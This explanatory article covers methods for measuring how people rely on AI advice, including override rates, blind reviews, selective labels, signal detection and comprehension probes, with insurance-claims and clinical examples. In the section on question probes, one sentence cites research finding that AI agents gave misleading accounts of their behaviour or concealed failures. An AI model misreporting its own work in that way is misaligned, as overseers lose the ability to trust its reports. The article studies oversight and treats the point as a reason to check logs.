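A drug alert appears after the doctor has ordered the drug, so dismissing the alert just leaves her original decision in place. But a claims recommendation appears before the handler has decided anything, so to override it she has to form her own view and perhaps defend it.

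The quickest choice is therefore to dismiss the alert for a doctor, but to accept the recommendation for a handler. The same habit of choosing the quickest option could produce both a 90 per cent override rate for alerts and a 93 per cent acceptance rate for recommendations.

A doctor can also be right to override a correct alert. A warning that two drugs interact may be true of a patient who needs both, and the doctor can prescribe them and monitor the patient. Clinical researchers therefore ask whether an override was appropriate, not just whether the alert was wrong. A recommendation to refer a claim is more specific than a drug warning, so overriding a correct one is harder to justify. Company policy can still justify it, so an adjudicator should record separately whether the AI was wrong and whether the user acted reasonably.

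### Comments that exposed broken alerts

Free text is messy, but it can reveal faults that a fixed list leaves out. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student reviewing overrides noticed some furious comments. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, followed this up for 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each. They read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic.

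Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken: they had fired at least once when, under their stated logic, they shouldn't have. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for something important in the chart. Together these 75 rules were 27 per cent of all the rules that had fired in the hospital group over nearly two years. A single misfire is a low bar for calling a rule broken, but the researchers didn't examine the rules with fewer comments, so the true number may be higher.

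The comments often revealed the fault. One rule warned about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin, and doctors objected that the level was normal. The rule sometimes fired because the laboratory had stored a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood sample was spoiled) instead of a number. After a repair, the alert fired 474 times a week, down from 977. Another rule recommended blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and didn't need the tests.

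The doctors who complained about the eye drops could not have known whether the software lacked the information or had it but didn't use it. The information was in the chart, but the rule left it out. When users choose between "the AI is wrong" and "the AI lacked information I have", they are therefore making a first guess that someone with access to the system needs to check.

Aaron and colleagues also tried to find the faulty rules automatically. Ranking rules by how often users commented put eight faulty rules in the top 20, fewer than the 12 or so expected from a random order. Using the content of the comments worked much better. Ranking by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, and a trained text classifier put 17 there. Comments can also reveal a rule that has been broken since its first day, which monitoring for sudden changes in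 alert volume would miss.

The comments averaged 25 characters, and the hospital group decided to send all of them to its maintenance team in a daily email. A larger system may need summaries. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) counted 85,886 comments in a year at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They had the language model GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts and compared its summaries with those of two physicians. Five experts, who didn't know which were which, rated the model's summaries higher for completeness (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and equally for accuracy (4.5 for both). Accuracy here means that the summary matched the comments, so if many doctors write that the patient already has the drug, someone still has to check the charts to see whether that's true.

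These alerts follow fixed rules, so an investigator can compare each firing with what the rule was meant to do. Most machine-learning models have no such specification. A cluster of angry comments about a model is a good place to start an investigation, but the company needs evidence about the cases themselves to establish that the model was wrong.

### How often the overrides are right

*When Should Your Team Override AI?* (Atanassova, Khan and Khan, 2026) proposes override rate and override accuracy as the main measures of whether a team's trust in AI is well calibrated. Team A's override accuracy is 71 per cent and Team B's is 10 per cent.

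Team B's figure equals the AI's overall error rate, which is what a team would get by rejecting outputs at random. Override accuracy therefore means little until the company compares it with that error rate. A figure of 40 per cent would be far better than chance if the AI were wrong 5 per cent of the time, but no better than chance if it were wrong 40 per cent of the time.

With an estimate of the AI's overall accuracy $q$, the company can also work out the catch rate $c$ from the override accuracy $v$ and the acceptance rate $A$:

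$$c = \frac{v(1-A)}{1-q}$$

Team A's catch rate is 0.714 × 0.07 ÷ 0.10, or 50 per cent. $q$ is hard to estimate because it requires verdicts on accepted outputs as well as rejected ones. Without $q$, the catch rate can't be calculated, and override accuracy alone can make a passive team look better than it is. A third team that overrode only ten outputs and was right every time would have an override accuracy of 100 per cent but a catch rate of 10 per cent.

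A low acceptance rate can also reveal a problem that usage statistics don't show. Young describes a group that keeps using an agent and gets good work from it but systematically overrides that work, so the group has delegated nothing even though its usage looks healthy.

When the output is more than a yes or no, the AI and the user who overrides it can both be wrong. A handler may replace the AI's £4,000 settlement with £2,000 when the correct amount was £3,500. Override accuracy counts that override in her favour because the AI was wrong, although she made the error three times as large. A company that deals in amounts should record how far each answer was from the correct one.

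The share of overrides judged appropriate varies widely between clinical studies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 drug-interaction overrides in primary care and classified 68.2 per cent as appropriate. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, so it doesn't represent doctors in general. According to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*, Nanji and colleagues looked at a wider range of alerts. Providers had overridden 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, and the researchers classified about half of those overrides as appropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent.

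Some of this spread comes from differences in what counts as a verdict. In the teaching hospital mentioned above, prescribers overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 very severe alerts, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of them. This suggests most of the overrides were tolerable, but a pharmacist who makes no recommendation hasn't necessarily concluded the prescriber was right.

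Overrides are easier to judge in forecasting, because sales figures usually arrive whether or not the planner changed the forecast. If the system predicts 1,000 units, the planner raises it to 1,200 and customers buy 1,150, the override has cut the error from 150 units to 50. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports comparisons of this kind at supply-chain companies. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones often made them worse, and planners did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Large adjustments may do better because planners make them when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and make small ones because they want to contribute. A company could test this by comparing the size and accuracy of each override with the planner's stated reason.

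Stock decisions are harder to assess because a shop can't sell what it didn't order, so an override affects the sales figures used to evaluate it. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) got round this with a field experiment at a car-parts retailer. Allowing merchants to override the system's decisions reduced profit on average but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. Those products have little sales history for a system to learn from, so merchants plausibly had more to add. If the retailer had seen only the average, it might have stopped merchants from overriding the system even where their overrides were useful.

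### Reasons that mislead

Suppose both teams have to choose from the four reasons, with "the AI is wrong" at the top of the list, and an auditor later settles every case. The (invented) results might be:

| Stated reason | Team A: overrides | AI in fact wrong | Team B: overrides | AI in fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | 36 | 31 | 58 | 6 |
| The AI lacked information I have | 22 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
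| Policy or preference | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Not relevant now | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **70** | **50** | **70** | **7** |

Before the audit, Team B appears to have found 58 errors and Team A 36. In fact, Team B found only six errors among the overrides it labelled "the AI is wrong", and mostly clicked the first option. A company can detect this habit by varying the order of the options between users, while keeping each person's order fixed so that nobody has to search for a familiar answer. If 80 per cent choose "the AI is wrong" when it is listed first and 35 per cent when it is third, much of the difference comes from its position.

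Users may also invent a reason after the fact. A handler who overrides a recommendation on a hunch has to choose a reason, and "the AI is wrong" sounds better than "I had a feeling". Even if her hunch was good, the developers would then look for a fault that doesn't exist. An option such as "hard to say" lets her answer honestly. Asking for a detail that someone can check also helps. For example, one comment in the Partners data was "on carvedilol", which a reviewer can confirm in the patient's chart within a minute.

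Even truthful override reasons cover only the outputs that users rejected, so they leave out the wrong outputs that users accepted. If developers rely on these reasons alone to improve a product, errors that no user notices will remain.

### The cost of requiring a reason

Requiring users to give a reason every time they override the AI, but not when they accept its recommendation, makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Singh and colleagues consider even ten seconds of structured input intolerable for a clinician who handles dozens of recommendations an hour, and call for one or two clicks instead.

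Let $p$ be the handler's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong. Accepting a wrong output costs her $L$, overriding a correct one costs her $M$, and giving a reason costs her $t$. She will override when the expected cost of accepting is higher:

$$pL > (1-p)M + t \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{M+t}{L+M}$$

Suppose a handler would spend 60 seconds of work to avoid accepting a wrong output and 20 to avoid overriding a correct one. If she doesn't have to give a reason, she overrides whenever she thinks the AI has more than a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. If giving a reason takes ten seconds, the threshold rises to 37.5 per cent. These figures reflect how much the mistakes affect her, which may be far less than they affect the company. For example, she may never face consequences for a fraudulent payment of £4,000, but she has to spend the ten seconds herself.

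Suppose this leads Team A to drop 20 of its 70 overrides, all cases where the team had some doubt, and the AI was wrong in six of them. The team now makes 50 overrides and is right in 44. Its override accuracy rises from 71 to 88 per cent and its acceptance rate from 93 to 95 per cent, which look like progress, but its catch rate falls from 50 to 44 per cent.

Requiring a reason to dismiss an interruptive alert has the opposite effect, because it makes dismissing the alert harder and obeying it relatively easy. A hospital may want this for a dangerous drug combination, but it should then treat the question as a safeguard and not use the override rate as a neutral measure of what doctors think of the alert.

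Making the reason optional removes most of the burden on users. Optional comments are useful for finding faults, because a single specific comment can be enough to expose a broken rule. They are a poor basis for estimating how common each reason is, though, since people with strong feelings or spare time will answer more often.

To produce estimates, the product can ask about a random sample of decisions, including acceptances. It should select the sample only after the user has decided, so that she can't avoid a question by changing her decision. If it asks about one decision in 15 regardless of what the user chose, accepting and overriding carry the same expected burden, and the handler's threshold returns to 25 per cent. But this would produce only about 67 questions per 1,000 outputs, and fewer than five of them would be about overrides.

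A compromise is to ask about one override in four and one acceptance in 20. This produces about 64 questions per 1,000 outputs, slightly fewer than the 70 produced by requiring a reason for every override. The handler's expected extra time for overriding is two seconds, which puts her threshold at 27.5 per cent. The analyst then has to count each sampled override four times and each sampled acceptance 20 times before reporting shares for all decisions.

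Users who accept a recommendation need their own options, such as "I checked the file and agree", "I had no way to check" and "I relied on the AI". Few people will choose the last one if their manager can see who answered, so the company should keep names out of managers' reports. The answers are more useful when compared with later verdicts on the same cases. If an audit finds that a handler marked a wrong recommendation as checked, either the file contained no sign of the error or she didn't check it properly. A second reader who sees only the original file can help establish which.

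## Finding out who was right: outcomes, blind reviews and withheld advice

Team A was right in 50 of its 70 overrides and Team B was right in seven, but a real company would not find these figures in its logs. Later outcomes and expert reviews can show whether the AI was right. Recording what users thought before they saw the AI's advice shows whether the advice changed their decisions.

### Later outcomes

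To match recommendations with outcomes, a company needs an identifier that follows each case to its result, a definition of the correct answer and a waiting period. An insurer could link each claim number to investigators' verdicts, reopened files and recovered payments, and mark the recommendation right or wrong after 12 months. The waiting period should be the same for every claim. If the analyst counts every error found so far, last year's acceptances will look worse than last month's because there has been more time to find their errors.

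Once engineers have built the link, each extra case costs almost nothing. The main drawback is delay, since the insurer may have replaced the model by the time it knows how good the old one was. Lee (2026) proposes a set of measures for human–AI teams in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, and suggests using proxies such as disagreements or escalations when the correct answer is late or expensive. These proxies measure overreliance poorly. People escalate a claim because it looks suspicious, so counting escalations misses the errors that nobody suspected.

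A more serious problem is that the handler's decision determines which outcomes the insurer sees. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. In a claims office, investigators reach a verdict only on the claims that handlers refer:

| AI recommends | Handler | Result | Does the insurer learn who was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Accepts | The insurer pays | Rarely |
| Pay | Overrides | An investigator examines the claim | Usually |
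| Refer | Accepts | An investigator examines the claim | Usually |
| Refer | Overrides | The insurer pays | Rarely |

Suppose the AI recommends paying 800 claims, of which 40 are fraudulent. Handlers pay 750 and refer 50, and investigators find fraud in 20 of the 50. The handlers pay the other 20 fraudulent claims, and two of these are later discovered. The handlers appear to have caught 20 of the 22 known frauds, or 91 per cent, but they actually caught 20 of 40, or 50 per cent. The insurer can't fairly compare the overrides with the acceptances, because investigators examined all of the overrides and almost none of the acceptances.

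The insurer can address this by investigating a random sample of the claims that handlers paid, after payment so that honest policyholders don't have to wait. If investigators examine one in ten, they should find about two of the 20 missed frauds, and the insurer can multiply that count by ten. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, but it isn't biased in the handlers' favour. Filling in the missing verdicts from similar claims doesn't solve the problem, because a handler may have referred a claim after the policyholder sounded evasive on the telephone, and analysts can't match claims on that.

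Selective labels matter less when someone can test the option that the user rejected. A demand planner can usually compare both forecasts with actual sales. A software team can run the same tests on an agent's rejected code and on the programmer's replacement, although tests only find the faults that somebody thought to check for. A hospital cannot make this comparison, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done under the treatment she did not receive.

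### Blind expert review

For a blind review, the company needs a random sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations, the file for each claim exactly as it stood at the time of the decision, and experts with time to read the files. Each reviewer decides the claim without seeing the AI's recommendation, the handler's decision or the outcome. The analyst then compares the reviewer's decision with the AI's recommendation and the handler's decision. Because overrides are rare, the analyst will usually sample a larger share of them and weight the results to correct for this.

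A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation may follow it for the same reasons the handler did. A reviewer who knows the claim proved fraudulent will find warning signs in details that looked ordinary at the time. Blinding reviewers to both the recommendation and the outcome removes these influences, but reviewers can still make the same mistakes as the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfake videos. It tested a scheme in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. When the first person was right and the AI wrong, the second person sided with the AI 53 per cent of the time. Cases that fool an AI apparently tend to fool people too. A single reviewer no more skilled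 than the handlers would therefore reject many of their correct overrides, so reviewers should be more expert than the handlers or have better evidence, such as a site inspection.

Even a good reviewer's mistakes can distort the catch rate. Suppose an expert is right 95 per cent of the time and reviews all 1,000 of Team A's outputs. She will mark as wrong 44 of the 880 correct recommendations that the team accepted, almost as many as the 50 real errors the team accepted. The measured catch rate will be about 35 per cent instead of 50. The company can remove most of these false alarms by sending the accepted cases she marked as wrong to a second reviewer, mixed with other cases so that the second reviewer can't tell which ones she marked.

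Blind review mainly requires expert time. Two reviewers who each spend 20 minutes per claim on 200 claims need about 133 hours in total. The reviewers also don't know what the handler learned by phone, so the file should include the handler's notes, and the review form should have an option for "can't tell from this file".

### Advice withheld until a first judgement

In a random share of claims, say one in 20, the product can hide the recommendation until the handler has entered her own decision, then show it and record her final decision. The company needs that first decision to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and to identify the cases that Lee calls "changed-to-wrong", in which a user abandons a correct answer after seeing the AI's. It also needs an outcome or a review to know which answers were correct.

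Comparing a person's first judgements with the AI's recommendations separates agreement from influence, even when nobody has established who was right. The handler in the earlier example accepted 156 of 200 recommendations, but her first judgement had matched the AI's in 130 of those 156, so the AI changed her mind at most 26 times.

Campagner and colleagues turn this comparison into an influence index. They measure how well the clinicians' final decisions agree with the AI's, subtract how well their first decisions agreed with it, and correct both figures for chance agreement. The results for their four diagnostic studies were:

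| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI studies have almost the same agreement, but the AI influenced decisions only in the X-ray study. This contrast is a useful illustration, but the numbers behind it are shaky. Endoscopy supplied about 12,000 of the 15,000 decisions, while the X-ray figure comes from seven orthopaedists who each read 12 images. The MRI subgroups all have an index between 0.03 and 0.18, which is hard to reconcile with an overall value of zero. The index rises when people switch to either right or wrong answers, so a high value is not necessarily good.

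Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) found in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 28 per cent of the time. They also report that appropriate reliance was well below 50 per cent, but this is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it sounds, because of how they count cases where the clinician and the AI were both right from the start. Their measure treats reliance in these cases as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rose, which was impossible for a clinician who was already certain.

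Asking people for a first judgement may make them stick to it. The company can measure this effect because the product chooses the claims at random. If handlers accept 78 per cent of recommendations on ordinary claims and 70 per cent after committing to an answer, the request has probably changed their behaviour, and the sampled claims are a poor guide to the rest.

Researchers can also compare people who see the advice with people who don't, as Berger and colleagues did for four of their datasets. Suppose 40 per cent of people without advice disagree with a correct AI, but only 25 per cent of people with advice do. Disagreement has fallen by 15 of a possible 40 percentage points, so about 38 per cent of those who would have disagreed accept the advice. Nobody has to commit to an answer and then revise it, but the method needs several people to judge each case and gives results only for groups.

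Withholding advice also slows handlers down on claims that the AI would have made easy, and it is unsuitable for emergencies. Some handlers will enter anything to get to the recommendation. The company can check for this by comparing their first judgements with outcomes, since these judgements will be much less accurate than their usual work.

### Discrimination and the tendency to accept

Once the company has estimated the catch rate $c$ and the false rejection rate $f$, it can ask whether users recognise errors or merely reject more or fewer outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. It assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion and that wrong outputs arouse more on average. The user rejects an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. The distance between the average suspicion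 for wrong and for correct outputs is her ability to discriminate, written $d'$:

$$d' = z(c) - z(f)$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.50)$ is 0 and $z(0.022)$ is about −2.0. A second quantity gives the position of the threshold:

$$b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(c) + z(f)]$$

A high $b$ means that the user tends to accept whatever the AI recommends. The table adds the third team mentioned earlier, which made only ten overrides and was right every time:

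| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | $d'$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 50% | 2.2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Team B | 7% | 7% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Third team | 10% | 0% | about 2.0 | 2.3 |

Team B can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones, so urging it to override more often would raise both of its rates. The third team seems to tell them apart about as well as Team A does, but it lets 90 of 100 errors through because it hardly ever overrides. It might improve a great deal just by acting on milder doubts.

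The third team's score is less certain than the others because $z(0)$ is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before calculating each rate, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. This makes the score finite, but with no false rejections, the score depends heavily on the correction. The formula also assumes that suspicion varies equally for correct and wrong outputs, which a company can't verify from one pair of rates.

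A high $d'$ doesn't prove that users evaluate the advice well, because people who know the task will reject many errors without considering the advice. The handler with 200 claims has a $d'$ of 1.40, but she would have scored 1.35 if she had ignored the AI and kept all her first judgements. On only the claims where she and the AI initially disagreed, her $d'$ is 0.84, which better measures how well she distinguishes good advice from bad.

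Berger and colleagues restrict their calculation to disagreements for this reason. Across their datasets, people switched to the AI's answer in an average of 34 per cent of disagreements where the AI was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.4. People were slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and they mostly kept their own answer in both cases.

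### From reliance to the quality of decisions

Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how accurate final decisions can be at a given acceptance rate. If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time and users accept 70 per cent of its outputs, anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the final decisions could be correct. Users who can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones would average 58 per cent, compared with 70 per cent if they accepted everything.

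Teams A and B use an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. With a 93 per cent acceptance rate, a team could get anywhere from 83 to 97 per cent of its decisions right. Team A gets 93 per cent right and Team B gets 84.4 per cent right, so the insurer would make fewer errors if the AI decided Team B's claims without the team. In yes-or-no decisions, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

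Users can also override so often that they can't improve on the AI. With a 90 per cent accurate AI, this happens once they reject 20 per cent of its outputs, because at most half of those rejections can be right. In general, users can improve on the AI only if their acceptance rate exceeds $2q-1$, where $q$ is the AI's accuracy.

Equal accuracy can result from very different behaviour. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, users of a 70 per cent accurate AI initially accept half its outputs at random, and half their decisions are right. One change to the product reduces acceptance to 30 per cent, and users catch every error but also reject many correct outputs. Another raises acceptance to 90 per cent, and users accept every error. Accuracy rises to 60 per cent in both cases, so a company that measured only accuracy would consider the two changes equally good.

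To distinguish such cases, Schoeffer and colleagues define a quality score, $Q$, that runs from 0 for the lowest accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate to 1 for the highest. When a team accepts a larger share of outputs than the AI gets right, $Q$ equals override accuracy, so Team A scores 0.71 and Team B 0.10. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend $Q$ for comparing studies that used different AIs. That seems unwise, because users who reject a few outputs at random score higher with a worse AI, even though their $d'$ is zero with either AI.

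### Two sources of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) separates two ways a person can waste good advice. She can follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or follow it in the wrong cases. The paper defines reliance as the probability that she follows the AI when it disagrees with her first judgement. It compares her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between her first answer and the AI's.

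In the handler's 200 claims, she and the AI first disagreed on 70. Suppose the only useful clue in those files is a handwritten invoice, which the AI can't read. In the 35 claims with an invoice, the handler's first judgement was right 25 times and the AI ten times. In the 35 without one, the AI was right 30 times and the handler five. The ideal is to trust the handler when there is an invoice and the AI when there isn't:

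| Way of deciding | Claims right, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the better party, here the AI | 160 |
| The handler's actual decisions | 164 |
| Use the clue perfectly, but follow the AI only as often as the handler did | 168.6 |
| Use the clue perfectly | 175 |

Combining the handler's judgement with the AI's could have added at most 15 correct decisions to the AI's 160, and she added four. She followed the AI in 26 of the 70 disagreements, when the ideal was 35. She lost 6.4 correct decisions, or 43 per cent of the possible gain, by following it too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 4.6, or 30 per cent, are discrimination loss, because she followed the AI in the wrong cases. She would benefit from relying on the AI more and from learning what the invoices mean.

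The distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little, and participants needed help recognising the questions it gets wrong.

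They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgements. Participants in such an experiment can't do much better than the AI, however carefully they use its advice.

Estimating the ideal is the difficult step. If every file is unique, an analyst who looks for the best choice on each one will pick the right answer every time, giving 190 correct claims in the handler's case. Guo and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group and test it on cases they held back. A company with a few hundred reviewed claims could form only a few broad groups, so its lower bound would probably not reflect clues that an experienced handler uses.

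### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

Counting outcomes can penalise a handler for accepting a sensible recommendation that later proves wrong. Comparing her with an ideal decision-maker avoids this, provided the ideal uses only what was known at the time. In the invoice example, a handler who uses the clue perfectly still accepts five wrong recommendations and rejects ten correct ones, but none of these 15 errors counts as a loss. Guo and colleagues also weight each mistake by how much the person could have expected to gain from choosing differently. A mistake counts for little if the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right, and for much more if the evidence clearly favoured one of them.

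An insurer can apply the same principle in a blind review by asking the reviewer for two verdicts. She first decides the claim from the original file, and the product locks her answer. She then sees the AI's recommendation and its record on similar claims, and judges whether the handler was reasonable to accept it. She needs this second step because the handler had the AI's opinion as evidence. The second verdict affects only how the insurer judges the handler, and an AI error that the handler accepted still counts as a miss in the catch rate.

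The principle is harder to apply when the handler could have found out more. If a policyholder staged a leak, the file might have contained nothing suspicious, but a five-minute call to the plumber might have exposed the fraud. Guo and colleagues take the available information as given, so their framework doesn't settle whether the handler should have made the call. The insurer has to decide how much checking it expects for a claim of that size, and it should tell handlers before it judges them by that standard.

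## Probes that ask users what they know

An audit can show that a handler accepted a wrong recommendation, but not whether she knew what it was based on. A question probe tests this directly: soon after a real AI output appears, the product asks the user a question about it and compares her answer with a record of the truth.

### Four questions and how to score them

| Question | Example | Where the right answer comes from | Score |
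|---|---|---|---|
| What did the AI just change? | "Which of these four files did the agent edit?" | The version history | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Which source did it use? | "Which of these documents did the AI open?" | The system's log | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| How likely is this output to be right? | "50, 70 or 90 per cent?" | A later outcome or blind review | Squared error, explained below |
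| What would happen if it were wrong? | "If this claim is fraudulent, can the company recover the payment?" | A key that claims specialists write in advance | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |

Questions about changes and sources take the least effort to run, because the product can mark the answers within seconds. It should mark them against its logs, not the AI's own summary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their behaviour or concealed failures. A log shows which documents the system opened but not which ones affected its output, so questions about sources should ask only what it opened.

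Longer questions can test whether someone understands the work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) gave programmers four multiple-choice questions about each piece of code, covering maintenance, summarisation, structure and what the code would do when run. The code stayed on the screen during the quiz, but a time limit of two to three minutes discouraged participants from putting off their reading until then.

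Comprehension scores seem to vary with how people work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood the code less well than users who reviewed each file. But the participants chose for themselves how to work, so the comparison doesn't establish that reviewing the files improved their understanding.

### Scoring a stated probability

A single answer of "90 per cent" is neither right nor wrong, so the company has to score many answers together. Suppose the product asks a handler about ten difficult claims and an audit later settles all of them, with these (invented) results:

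| Stated chance that the AI is right | Answers | AI in fact right | Share right | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.65 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **60%** | **2.82** |

Her answers are well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the outputs she rates at 90 per cent are right, and likewise for the other bands. She was overconfident in the top band, where only 60 per cent of the outputs were right.

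The Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts, puts all ten answers into one number:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that the AI was right, and $o_i$ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0. An answer of 90 per cent adds 0.01 to the sum if the AI was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. The handler's score is 2.82 ÷ 10, or 0.282.

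A user doesn't improve her expected score by exaggerating her confidence. If she believes an output has a 70 per cent chance of being right and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 90 per cent, it is 0.25, which is worse.

The score needs a baseline. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time without reading anything would have scored 0.25, better than the handler. Someone who knew only that the AI was right on 60 per cent of such claims, and answered 60 per cent every time, would have scored 0.24. This person would be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about any particular claim, so good calibration alone isn't evidence of awareness.

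If the handler had stated the true share in each band, she would have scored 0.237, barely better than 0.24. Correcting her overconfidence would therefore remove most of the excess error but leave her almost unable to tell which recommendations were wrong.

Ten answers are too few to judge a handler. If a perfectly calibrated handler is 90 per cent sure that the AI is right on each of five claims, the AI will still be wrong on at least two of them about 8 per cent of the time. The company should pool answers over several months or across a team. To score the answers fairly, it has to audit accepted claims as well as overridden ones.

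### Freezing the task or asking during it

Question probes come from research on situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on in a changing task such as flying an aircraft. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into perceiving information, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Asking users what the AI changed or which source it used tests perception. Asking how likely the output is to be right tests understanding, and asking what an error would cause tests projection.

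In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers stop a simulation at an unpredictable moment and hide the displays. An air traffic controller, for example, then says from memory where the aircraft are and which two are getting too close. The researchers compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) presents two studies and concludes that the interruptions did not disturb people's normal behaviour.

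In Francis Durso's Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The experimenter asks one question at a time, and the operator can put off answering until she is less busy. Because the operator can look up the answer, the experimenter also times her response. An operator who already knows the answer will respond at once, one who knows where to look will take a little longer, and one who has lost track will take longest.

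*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. It reports that SAGAT detected a difference the researchers expected, for instance between two display designs, in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies. This share is called its sensitivity. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, sensitivity was 94 per cent. SPAM's sensitivity was 64 per cent.

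These percentages depend on the researchers being right to expect a difference, since a method that correctly finds none is counted as insensitive. Much of the comparison also comes from Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), and Endsley invented one of the two methods.

The evidence on disruption is less settled. SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in six of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. This result is plausible because SPAM's questions compete with the task for attention, whereas SAGAT freezes the task before asking. But other reviews that Moens and colleagues cover concluded that freezes are intrusive, and one construction study found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT.

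Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* that SAGAT requires freezing a simulation, which limits its use in real settings. This is less of a problem in a claims office than in a control tower, because a claim doesn't change while the handler answers a question. A product could cover the file for ten seconds without harm, though it could not do that to a doctor in an emergency. If an agent is running, the product would have to pause it or save the right answer at the moment the question appears.

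Pop-up questions at work have a precedent in a military training exercise. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, the exercise paused twice a day until staff officers had answered a SAGAT questionnaire that appeared on their monitors.

For most office products, leaving the file visible and setting a short time limit seems better. The handler needs to know where an invoice number is and what it means, but her job doesn't require her to remember it. Hiding the file makes sense when the company wants to know what she took in before she decided.

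### High confidence and missed defects

Situation awareness research gives little support for asking users to rate their own awareness, though this would be easier than using factual probes. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between a popular self-rating scale and people's answers to such probes. In one study that asked people for both an answer and their confidence in it, those who rated their own awareness higher were more confident but less accurate.

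Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar gap with a coding agent. Thirty-six participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each used the agent to write six short functions. They had to run automatic checks before submitting each one. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that the checks missed. In the remaining two, the code visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

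In one task, the function had to add up a gym member's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. (One of the 72 tasks had no usable result.) After each task, they rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed the defect. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they didn't. In the last three, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

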